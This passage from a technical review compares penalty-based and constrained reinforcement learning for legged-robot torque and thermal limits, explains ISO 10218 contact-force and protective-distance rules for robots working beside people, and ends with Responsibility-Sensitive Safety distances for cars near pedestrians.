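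The comparison favours constraints partly because the engineers started with a low penalty and raised it in steps of a hundred. A better first guess would have saved several rounds, but they could not have inferred the final penalty of 1,000 from a slip limit of 0.1 metres per second.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether settings tuned for one robot work on another. They tuned a penalty-based policy with 12 reward terms for Raibo, then used the same settings for Anymal C, which weighs twice as much. Anymal C followed commands poorly and held its hips at odd angles. The constrained method's settings transferred much better. On Raibo, the penalty-based policy had followed commands more accurately than the constrained one, with an error of 0.359 against 0.498, because its reward was more sensitive to small errors. When the constrained method used the same form of reward,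 its error fell to 0.367 on Raibo but was 0.547 on Anymal C, so it still lost some accuracy in the transfer.

The constrained method still required manual choices:

- The engineers set limits for body height, foot clearance and foot height according to each robot's size.
- They raised the slip limit from 0.2 metres per second for the four-legged robots to 0.5 for Atlas, whose simulated feet are boxes instead of spheres.
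- They chose Atlas's hip range after watching online videos of the robot walking.
- They based the limits on slip and unwanted body motion on logs from training.

Most of these numbers have physical meanings, so they are easier to choose and justify than penalty weights. But a limit taken from training logs reflects what a policy can achieve and is weak evidence of what is safe.

Torque should be the best case for the argument because its range and limit needed no adjustment between robots, but it was also the only quantity that still needed a tuned penalty. One of the three rewards penalises squared torque, and even after an automatic correction for mass, the engineers varied its weight by a factor of 30, from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for Mini-cheetah. Since every robot finished well inside the torque limit, this penalty may have done more than the constraint to keep torque down, but no experiment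 tested this by removing the constraint.

Later comparisons of constraints with penalties give mixed results. In simulation, Panchal and colleagues found that well-designed smoothness penalties came close to their constraints. Depending on the measure, violations occurred on 0.15% to 0.31% of steps with penalties and 0.10% to 0.16% with constraints, though the penalty-based policy performed the task slightly better. The gap was larger on the real G1, where the constrained policy changed its arm commands 2.5 times less abruptly. The constrained policy also carried a 1.2-kilogram load over several kinds of ground without help, while an operator had to keep the penalty-based policy stable.

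### Many constraints on humanoids

Atlas met all 11 constraints, but only in simulation. Kim and colleagues ran their policies on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. Researchers who later worked with real humanoids found long lists of constraints harder to use.

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, to walk with less energy. They tried several sets of constraints, including those Kim and colleagues had used, and training became less stable as the number of constraints grew. They suggest this happened because a humanoid has far fewer ways of walking that satisfy every constraint at once. They kept two constraints, on energy and left-right symmetry, and enforced them with Lagrange multipliers.

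A basic log-barrier method did poorly in their tests. It failed to meet the energy limit with one weight on the energy barrier, and when the weight was ten times larger it met the limit but the robot's episodes became shorter. This version lacked the working limit that follows the policy, so the result isn't direct evidence against the method used on the seven robots. Penalties did no better when Huang and colleagues tried a range of weights for energy use. Low weights saved too little energy, and high weights made the robot fall.

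*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (October 2026) credits the earlier work on four-legged robots with making controllers easier to interpret and tune. But it objects that such methods need a separate cost predictor for each constraint, which complicates training and makes it less stable as constraints are added. Kim and colleagues had already reduced the computation by using one network with a separate output for each cost. With ten constraints, the shared network took about 10% as long as the rest of training, compared with 25% for separate networks. The difficulty reported for humanoids is finding a policy that satisfies every constraint, and sharing a network does not make that easier.

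The number of constraints is probably not the whole explanation, since Panchal and colleagues limited four quantities for two groups of joints on a real humanoid. They enforced these limits differently, by ending training episodes early, and tuned them by hand to the robot's normal motion. They call this manual tuning a main limitation of their method because robots with different motors may need new values.

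Huang and colleagues also had to search for their energy limit, starting from the energy used by a policy trained with penalties. Each search took about four hours, and the limit depended on speed. It was 60 joules per 24-second episode at 0.1 metres per second and 80 joules at 0.2. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) somewhat reduces this kind of repeated work by letting engineers use different constraint settings in training and deployment, and adjust them on the finished robot.

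## Strict and graded torque limits on the Solo-12 quadruped

A torque limit also needs a rule for how severely training treats a robot that exceeds it. In *CaT* (short for "constraints as terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) compared strict and graded enforcement on Solo-12, a light four-legged research robot with 12 motorised joints. They wanted to keep the torque at every joint at or below 3 N·m to protect the motors. In their algorithm, each violation carries a chance of ending the robot's future reward. The algorithm has no Lagrange multiplier and never calculates whether the policy is within a budget.

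### How a violation ends future reward

Engineers who train walking robots usually end an episode when the robot falls, which costs it all the reward it would have earned afterwards. CaT extends this to every constraint and makes the loss depend on the size of the violation. At each step, the algorithm calculates the excess c over each limit, which is zero if the robot is within it. The termination probability is

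δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of p × min(c/m, 1)

where m is a running average of the largest excess in recent training batches, and p is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that constraint. The algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and all later ones by 1 − δ. The simulation itself continues, so the robot can learn to recover.

Suppose a knee applies 3.6 N·m, 0.6 over the limit. If m is 2.4 and p is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.6/2.4 = 0.0625, and the robot loses 6.25% of its reward from that step onwards. At 5.4 N·m or more, it would lose 25%. With the discount factor of 0.99 used for Solo-12, a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step has an expected future reward of about 100, and the 3.6 N·m torque reduces that by 6.25. Training will still favor exceeding the limit if doing so adds more reward than the violation removes.

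Losses compound, so ten such steps in a row leave the robot with 52% of its future reward. The rule also becomes stricter as the robot improves. Once the largest recent excess has fallen to 0.6 N·m, a torque of 3.6 N·m cuts its future reward by the full 25%.

Solo-12 had more than 60 constraints, because each joint and foot has its own. If 60 constraints each removed 5% of the reward separately, the robot would keep less than 5% of it. Applying only the largest reduction leaves it with 95%. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies CaT to spacecraft, adds that designers can introduce new constraints without retuning the old ones. However, a smaller violation doesn't reduce the reward any further while a larger one is in progress. If a joint's acceleration gives a δ of 0.2 and its torque gives 0.1,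 the robot loses 20% of the reward whether or not it reduces the torque.

### Hard and soft constraints

Chane-Sane and colleagues treated collisions of the robot's body or knees, and foot contact forces above 50 newtons, as hard constraints with p = 1.0. The other constraints, including torque, were soft. For these, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore freely at first and had to keep to the limits more closely later.

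The penalty for violating a hard constraint can depend on the size of the violation. A collision either happens or doesn't, so any collision removes all future reward. Foot force is graded, so exceeding the limit by 10 newtons when m is 40 removes only 25% of future reward.

Neither setting guarantees a particular violation rate. The designer chooses p, trains the policy and then measures how often it exceeds 3 N·m, much as with a tuned penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, which also uses CaT, describes some remaining violations of soft constraints as an expected property of the method.

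### Why strict enforcement failed in training

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared CaT in simulation with two strict methods and with N-P3O, their version of the P3O algorithm. One strict method ended all future reward after a violation of any size. The other kept the CaT formula but set p to 1.0 for every constraint. The robots walked on flat ground, and the results are averages over four training runs.

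| Method | Total reward | Time with any joint above 3 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends future reward | 0 | not applicable |
| Every constraint hard | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

N-P3O struggled to converge with the full set of constraints, so the researchers turned its two gait constraints into rewards, which makes the comparison with it slightly uneven. The strict methods still clearly failed, because neither learned to walk. In Safety Gym, by contrast, robots trained with a limit of zero learned their tasks but kept committing a few violations.

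Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so a strict rule removes every reward and leaves training with nothing to learn from. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step but commits the worst recent violation at every step. With p = 0.05, the formula gives an expected reward of about 16 out of a possible 100. Halving the size of the violations raises this to 28, so the algorithm can detect the improvement. If any violation ends all future reward, the expected reward is zero before and after the same improvement. If every constraint is hard, the expected reward rises from zero to only about 1, and only if the robot halves its worst violations of all 60 constraints together.

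### Strict in training and strict in use

CaT trained its policy with the same 3 N·m limit, and that policy stayed within it 99.5% of the time. The zeros in the table therefore do not show that the limit is physically unattainable. A policy that never exceeds it may exist, even though strict training did not produce one.

Graded training alone is not enough if the motors cannot tolerate any excess torque. One option is to train with the graded rule and enforce the limit in software when the robot runs, as on the PR2 arm. Solo-12's policy makes 50 decisions a second, so a violation rate of 0.5% means about 15 violations a minute. If these were evenly spread, the software would have to intervene roughly every four seconds. With a violation rate of 8%, it would have to intervene about 240 times a minute, and the robot would behave much less like the policy that training optimised.

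A torque cap can also make a legged robot fall if it takes effect while a leg is catching the robot's weight. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers have mostly used such caps on fixed or slow-moving machines, where losing torque doesn't threaten balance. A cap on joint position is easier to enforce. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, a controller that ran alongside the trained policy kept a walking robot's hip within a set range. Without that constraint, the hip hit its mechanical stop.

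### Success and violations on a real obstacle course

Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested CaT on the real robot with four obstacles: stairs climbed forwards, stairs climbed sideways, a slope, and a platform about as high as the robot's body. They trained each version four times and tested each resulting policy ten times per obstacle, for 160 attempts per version.

The first version defined the task as a reward for following the commanded velocity, and the second as a constraint to stay within 0.2 metres per second of it. The table gives the success rate, followed by the share of time any joint's torque exceeded 3 N·m.

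| Obstacle | Velocity as a reward | Velocity as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% / 0.5% | 90.6% / 1.7% |

On average, the second version exceeded the torque limit more often and succeeded more often, but the extra violations did not help on every obstacle. It had 18 more successes in total, 17 of them on the sideways stairs. On the forward stairs and the slope, it exceeded the limit at least four times as often and succeeded slightly less.

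The first version often stayed at the bottom of the stairs instead of climbing them sideways. Staying there probably takes little torque, so its 0.3% violation rate on this task may be low partly because it often didn't attempt the climb. Reporting violations separately for successful and failed attempts would make the comparison fairer.

Chane-Sane and colleagues think the second version explores unsafe behaviour more readily to meet its velocity constraint. Taking only the largest value may contribute to this. When the robot is far below its commanded speed, that violation can set δ by itself, and a smaller torque violation then doesn't increase δ.

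Adding requirements can make a robot less safe. CaT normally switched off its constraints on walking style, such as keeping the body level, when the ground was uneven. In a third version that always kept them on, the robot succeeded in only 34.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 3.7% of the time. A robot has to tilt its body to climb a platform, so the requirement to stay level conflicted with the task.

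### Later tests on other robots

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) used CaT on the Unitree Go2, a larger quadruped, with a torque limit of 20 N·m and limits on joint velocity, joint acceleration, changes in command and body tilt. They measured the violation rate for every limit and joint and reported the highest. In simulation, the highest rate was 0.5% with CaT, 1.9% when penalties replaced the constraints, and 53.4% with no limits.

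The gap between CaT and the penalties was wider for torque alone. The penalty-trained policy exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often as the CaT policy, and its largest excess was 37.8 N·m, about 14 times CaT's. However, the penalties used a single weight for every limit, whatever its units, and the researchers tried only three values. Separately tuned weights might have done better.

Low violation rates in simulation did not always hold on the real robot. A CaT policy trained without a penalty on power use had a violation rate of 0.86% in simulation and 0.7% on real flat ground, but 14% to 16% on two real obstacle courses. With the power penalty, the rate on those courses was about 1%. Kordos and colleagues attribute the difference to gait. The policy trained without the penalty bounded with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which left little room for timing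 errors. Each policy had only five attempts per course, but the difference is large enough to suggest that designers should measure violations on hardware and on the hardest terrain the robot will meet.

In theory, power penalties can weaken CaT. The factor 1 − δ shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so a power penalty of 0.4 falls to 0.3 when δ is 0.25 and vanishes when δ is 1. High torque and high power tend to occur together, so the penalty tends to shrink most when power use is high. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* avoids this by rewarding low power use instead. The problem may not always be serious, since adding a power penalty reduced violations in the Go2 results.

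The lunar controller, tested on a simulated Go2 with an arm, exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, or about one step every five and a half minutes. Without soft constraints, it exceeded the limit 13.92% of the time. The robot had no hard violations in 5,000 ten-second episodes, so the true share of episodes with a hard violation is below about 0.06% at 95% confidence. However, lunar gravity makes it easier to keep torque low, and the tests did not include a real robot.

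The same robot exceeded its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58% of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so it could reach them in ten seconds only by moving at the limit throughout. The robot violated this soft constraint because the task left no spare time, and a designer could have spotted the conflict before training.

Methods with explicit budgets can also reach very low torque violation rates. *PPO-EAL* (2026) tested several on Anymal C and required violation rates of at most 1% for joint position, 0.1% for velocity and 0.005% for torque. Three methods met all the thresholds, including two versions of the paper's own method. The torque threshold is a hundredth of the rate CaT achieved on Solo-12, but the robots and torque limits differ, so this does not show that either algorithm is stricter.

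The laboratory that built CaT has since used it on the two-legged Bolt, which has the same motors as Solo-12. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* reports that the real robot collapsed immediately unless the simulation modelled joint friction accurately. Friction also affects how much torque a movement needs, so a poor friction model makes torque violations in simulation a less reliable guide to violations on the real robot.

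### Brief peaks, sustained heat and cut-offs

Fifteen violating steps a minute add up to 0.3 seconds above the limit. The percentage of violating steps is not enough to determine whether this harms a motor, because that depends on how the motor fails.

If the danger is a brief torque peak that breaks a gear, the size of the largest excess matters most. One step at 9 N·m could do more damage than a thousand steps at 3.1 N·m. CaT's graded rule suits this case because it penalizes larger violations more, although it penalizes all excesses above m equally. The designer should also report the highest measured torque, as Kordos and colleagues did, and record it at the low-level controller's rate, which is 10,000 updates a second on Solo-12.

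Overheating is a different problem, because the main source of heat in these motors grows with the square of torque, and the heat builds up over minutes. Suppose one gait holds a joint constantly at 2.9 N·m, while another uses 1 N·m but jumps to 6 N·m on 0.5% of steps. The first gait's average squared torque is 8.4, against about 1.2 for the second, so it produces roughly seven times as much of this heat. But a cost that starts at 3 N·m doesn't penalize the first gait at all, because its torque never exceeds that limit.

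Termination also does little to discourage prolonging an overload. If each step of an overload removes 25% of the remaining future reward, only about 0.3% is left after 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. Measured from its start, a ten-second overload is therefore penalized hardly more than a half-second one, though it heats the motor far longer. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for a closely related method. Two policies can have the same chance of surviving the termination rule while one has a vastly larger total violation. They consider a cumulative budget the natural choice for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, and motor heat is closer to these than to a brief peak.

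Using temperature as the cost doesn't work well either. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat in a Go2 motor raises its temperature by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, although the motor would eventually settle about 20 degrees hotter. A training episode lasts seconds, so the temperature cost barely differs between a hot gait and a cool one. They instead average each joint's squared torque and speed over about a second, then use a thermal model to predict the temperature each motor would reach if the robot kept walking that way. The policy's penalty depends mainly on the hottest motors.

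With a 5-kilogram load, a Go2 without this penalty overheated and shut down after 19 minutes. With the penalty, the robot walked for 174 minutes in a room four degrees warmer, until the battery ran out. Its hottest motor stayed 14 degrees below the shutdown temperature. The policy does not observe motor temperature, so the robot walks the same way whether the motors are hot or cold.

Other thermal methods do use motor temperature. The robot in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) kept its motors below their temperature threshold while carrying a 3-kilogram load, but it walked cautiously even when the motors were cool, which made slopes and stairs harder. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) tries to avoid this unneeded caution with a second policy that adjusts the normal gait as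 the motors heat up.

If the hardware has a cut-off, the cost must start before that point. The Go2 shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C, so an average over the 12 motors can look safe just before the robot stops. A designer could use the hottest motor's predicted temperature as the cost and set the limit some degrees below 86. If the hardware instead cut power whenever torque passed 3 N·m, a violation rate of 0.5% could mean up to 15 cut-offs a minute. The designer would then need to train with a lower limit, cap torque in software just below the cut-off, and check that the robot can still keep its balance when the cap applies.

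## Contact-force and distance limits for robots that work beside people

A designer can choose the torque limit that protects a motor and how strictly to enforce it. When an industrial arm works beside people, the international standard ISO 10218 determines much of that choice. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build robots into a workplace. The standard allows two main ways for a person and a moving robot to share a space. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it.

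### What the 2025 edition changed

The 2011 edition listed methods for shared workspaces but gave few details. In 2016 a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied limits on force, pressure and speed. According to the foreword and introduction to Part 2 (ISO, 2025), the new edition incorporates most of that specification's requirements and adds others on cybersecurity. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application, including the tool and workpiece, can be verified as collaborative. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots gives the example of a weak robot that handles a knife.

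Part 1 of ISO 10218 now divides robots into two classes, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) gives the Class I limits as a manipulator mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these is in Class II. A 10-kilogram mass moving at 250 millimetres per second has 0.31 joules of kinetic energy, almost the same as the 0.30 joules that Mulkana and colleagues allowed in their handover experiments.

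The standard's annex with the distance formula is normative, so integrators must follow it. The annex with the contact limits is only informative, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it keeps the 2016 values. They still consider it an essential reference because the standard's main text refers to it and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

Part 2 covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare, household robots and service robots that the public can approach, so a designer of a home robot cannot assume the same limits are suitable.

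### The onset of pain as the limit for contact

According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 treats any unintended contact as a hazard and does not allow it to cause more than the onset of pain. Even slight injuries are unacceptable. The limit includes a margin because contact exceeds it before causing injury.

The specification sets limits for 29 body locations. Force limits apply to blunt contact and pressure limits to contact with edges or corners. A robot needs to meet both, because 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, while the same force on 1 square centimetre produces ten times that pressure.

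Each body location also has separate limits for clamping and impact. In clamping (quasi-static contact), the robot traps the body part, while in an impact (transient contact), the body part can recoil. According to slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, ISO/TS 15066 gives absolute limits for clamping, multiplies them by a scaling factor for impact, and does not allow impacts to the head or neck. The 2025 edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head.

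The pressure limits come from a study of 100 people at the University of Mainz. The researchers applied a steady load with a small, angular plunger, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements* from DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers. The study therefore supports limits for clamping against a semi-sharp part but provides no direct evidence about impacts or blunt surfaces.

Other values came from published literature. In a later report, DGUV objects that nobody had verified these preliminary limits in experiments on people. For that report, researchers tested over 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressure device for clamping, and Fraunhofer IFF calculated new limits for all 29 body locations. DGUV calls the new limits promising successors, but the 2025 edition kept the old values. Nelson Shea describes the specification's pain-threshold values as conservative,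 which may be true for most people, but estimates from the literature cannot establish this for every location.

Pain thresholds also vary from person to person, so setting a single limit means deciding how many people it should protect. A sample of 100 is small for this purpose. If 1% of workers were unusually sensitive, the study would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

### From a permitted force to an arm speed

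A robot controller needs a speed limit, so the integrator has to convert the permitted force. A simple model treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. The energy of the approach compresses the spring, and setting the two energies equal gives

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

F is the permitted force, and m_R and m_H are the effective moving masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose the robot's mass is 4 kilograms, the hand's is 0.6 kilograms, the stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre and the permitted impact force on the hand is 280 newtons. Then μ is 0.52 kilograms and the maximum speed is about 1.4 metres per second.

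Suppose the hand is against a table and the clamping limit is 140 newtons. The hand cannot recoil, so μ is the robot's full 4 kilograms and the maximum speed falls to 0.26 metres per second. The motors must also stop pushing on contact, or the force will keep rising. Only part of the fivefold reduction in speed comes from halving the force limit, and the rest comes from the hand being unable to move away. An integrator may therefore gain more speed by removing places where a hand could get trapped than by negotiating a higher force limit.

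A designer can also allow a higher speed by choosing a tool with a larger contact area. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* standard on contact with machinery limits the mildest class of impacts to 0.18 joules per square centimetre, with a minimum contact area of 0.8 square centimetres. At that minimum area the limit is 0.144 joules, which allows a 4-kilogram arm to move at about 0.27 metres per second if it transfers all its energy. A rounded tool with a contact area of 5 square centimetres could transfer 0.9 joules, which raises the speed to 0.67 metres per second. The tool would also have to meet the draft's separate force limit.

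Speed limits based on the worst-case contact lengthen cycle times when they apply everywhere. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) note that integrators often hold the robot to the lowest admissible speed across its whole workspace. Their system instead locates the person with a camera and a neural network, and slows the robot to a safe contact speed only when somebody is close. In a screw-fastening task, this cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. The experiment involved few people and one kind of task, and Bricher and Müller state that the system is not certified for use.

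### The protective distance

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. The minimum gap is the protective separation distance:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking.
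- C is how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

The person's speed has the largest effect on the required separation distance. According to Bricher and Müller, ISO/TS 15066 assumes a speed of 1.6 metres per second when the system doesn't measure the person's speed, or 2.0 metres per second at distances below half a metre. For a real arm, *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and calculates a stopping time of 0.43 seconds from the arm's maximum deceleration and the measured computing time. At 1.6 metres per second, the person could cover 0.85 metres in the combined 0.53 seconds.

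If the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second and brakes at a constant rate, it travels 0.10 metres while reacting and about 0.22 metres while braking. With 0.10 metres for C, 0.05 metres for Z_d and a negligible Z_r, the protective distance is 1.31 metres. The table shows how this distance changes when one part of the system changes.

| System | Protective distance |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.31 m |
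| Reaction time of 0.3 s | 1.83 m |
| Stopping time of 0.86 s | 2.22 m |
| Half the robot speed, same deceleration | 0.76 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required separation, because both the person and the robot keep moving. Camera systems are prone to such delays. Bricher and Müller found the longest delays when an event occurred just after the camera had captured an image, since most of the processing then had to run twice. They measured each algorithm for 300 seconds, which is long enough to compare algorithms but too short to establish a worst case.

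Critics consider the calculation too cautious. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) argues against the usual method's assumption that a person moves at constant velocity and comes closest only after the robot has stopped. It proposes a controller that accounts for the person's measured acceleration and can move the robot aside. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes methods that let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 metres away if sensors track the person continuously. These methods address a real inefficiency, but they make safety depend on more complicated sensing. Bricher and Müller point out that functional-safety standards require the reaction time to include worst-case software delays and hardware faults, and these allowances could offset much of the reduction in distance.

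### How often the robot stops

A larger field also makes the robot stop for more people who are only passing by. If people crossed the floor evenly in all directions, the number entering a circular field would grow in proportion to its radius. Ten stops an hour at 1.31 metres would become 14 with the slower sensor and 17 with the slower brakes. Real traffic follows aisles, so the change can be much more abrupt. An aisle 1.5 metres from the robot lies outside the 1.31-metre field but inside the two larger ones, so enlarging the field to either size would make everyone walking along that aisle trigger a stop.

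The size of the field therefore involves a trade-off, which Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, express as a cost to minimise:

c_s × stop rate + c_p × (1 − v/v_nom)

The first term is the time lost to stops and restarts, and the second is the time lost by running below the nominal speed, v_nom. In the example, suppose an aisle begins 1.25 metres from the robot and causes 30 stops an hour, each taking 20 seconds. The robot then loses 10 minutes an hour, or 17% of its time. At 90% of v_nom, its protective distance shrinks to 1.19 metres. If that leaves six stops an hour, the robot loses 3% of its time to stops and at most 10% to slower motion, so it produces more than it would at v_nom.

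Bajrami and colleagues applied the method at two industrial partners. Cameras recorded where people walked over several shifts, and software replayed those paths against each permitted field. In one cell the proposed field shrank from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Confidentiality agreements prevented full publication of the data, so outsiders cannot check how much of the gain came from the new fields.

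Every candidate field assumes a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The method uses traffic data only to choose among fields that already meet the requirement, so it does not make a field smaller than the formula allows, even where people rarely enter it. Held and colleagues' torque cap, by contrast, permits more torque when the measured failure rate is low.

Other measurements suggest that fixed fields can make tasks take much longer. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller that continuously adjusts its safety zones and cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static implementation of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method. These are best cases from idealised conditions, and a factory should expect smaller reductions. Stops also make output harder to predict, so *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot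 Collaboration* (2025) trains a network to forecast the slowdowns.

In a German survey that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% of integrators said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Yet only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. Changing an approved cell requires a new risk assessment, and Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any companies beyond their first two. Some productivity is therefore lost because approved designs are hard to change, even when the standard would permit a better one.

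Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurement requirements to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, which could discourage companies from using robots beside people. They also expect limited disruption, because leading manufacturers followed the drafts and already meet many of the requirements.

### No quota of violations, but a required reliability

The standard does not give the robot a violation budget. A policy limited to an average of 0.025 violations per step, running at 100 steps a second, can commit 9,000 violations an hour and stay within its budget. An integrator cannot use a similar average to justify contacts above the pain limit or movement inside the protective distance. When a person enters the protective field, the robot stops and production is lost. In a simulated hazard zone, by contrast, entry itself uses up part of the violation budget.

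Sensors, controllers and brakes can fail, so the standard sets a minimum reliability for each safety function, such as stopping the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that Class II robots need performance level d or safety integrity level 2, two established grades of reliability. Class I robots, which are light, weak and slow, need only performance level b or safety integrity level 1. The 2011 edition required the higher grades for all robots. The new edition's approach resembles an expected-damage budget, in which less harmful failures may happen more often.

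Engineers express the reliability of a safety function as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a function is allowed one dangerous failure per million hours. A company with 1,000 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, should expect about five such failures a year. The injury rate should be much lower, because a failure injures someone only if a person needs the protection before anyone notices the fault. This allowance covers only equipment faults, so a robot programmed to exceed its limits at the same rate would still violate the standard.

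The 2025 edition also gives designers more freedom in how they reach the required rate of dangerous failures. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-controller maker KEBA, Markus Winter explains that the previous edition required a particular architecture, known as category 3, but the new edition does not if that rate is low enough. The interview suggests that this could allow single-channel designs, which have no duplicate circuit to take over after a fault. These could be cheaper, but their safety depends more heavily on the accuracy of the estimated failure rate.

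The assumed walking speed also contains a tolerance. In the 1.31-metre example, a person running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.59 metres before the robot stopped, so they could reach it while it was still moving even if every component worked correctly. Part 2 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so if people are likely to run near the robot, the integrator has to use a larger field or a physical barrier.

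## How much room a car must leave a pedestrian

A factory robot can stop whenever somebody comes too close and lose only production, but a car that stopped for everyone within reach would hardly move in a town. Its pedestrian buffer must therefore depend on speed and circumstances. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, has published formulas for this buffer, and Autoware, an open-source driving system, has public default settings for it.

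### A stopping distance that engineers can check by proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They began with a budget for fatal accidents, arguing that society would want automated cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers in the United States, who have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving.

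Counting accidents is not a realistic way to verify this accident budget, as was also true of the one in Held and colleagues' driving example. Verifying it with 95% confidence at 30 miles an hour would take about 90 billion miles without a fatality, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The researchers therefore wanted a rule that engineers could check by proof.

The rule for a car behind another road user is a minimum distance:

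d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

- v_r is the speed of the car behind, and v_f is the speed of the road user in front.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- a is the most that the car may accelerate during its response time.
- b is the weakest braking that the car will apply after responding.
- B is the hardest braking that the car expects from the road user in front.

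The first two terms are the distance the car covers while it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the road user in front covers while stopping.

For a stationary pedestrian in the car's path, v_f is zero, so the last term disappears. Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, it needs 5 + 0.25 + 11²/8, or about 20.4 metres. At 5 m/s, it needs about 7.3 metres, so halving the speed cuts the distance by almost two-thirds.

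Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the car is closer to the pedestrian than the safe distance. The car must then make a proper response, which is to brake at b or harder, once the response time has passed, until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. It breaks the rule only if it fails to do this. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, an indicator cost on the distance would penalise the car immediately, while RSS would penalise it only if it failed to brake.

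### How far the pedestrian might move

RSS applies the same reasoning to the pedestrian. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, a standing person might set off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the person has a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², so they could move 0.5 metres before stopping. The car must be able to respond and brake without entering a circle of that radius around the person, which at 10 metres per second requires about 20.9 metres in total.

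The circle grows with the pedestrian's speed. With the same settings, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 2.4 metres to stop, and one running at 10 kilometres per hour needs about 5.2 metres. The paper gives roughly 15 metres for the runner, which doesn't follow from its stated settings.

However, the circle does not grow with the car's speed. A car that drives straight past a standing pedestrian with 0.6 metres to spare stays outside the circle whether it is travelling at 2 or 15 metres per second. The 0.5 metres also relies on the pedestrian noticing the car and stopping, and someone looking at a phone may do neither.

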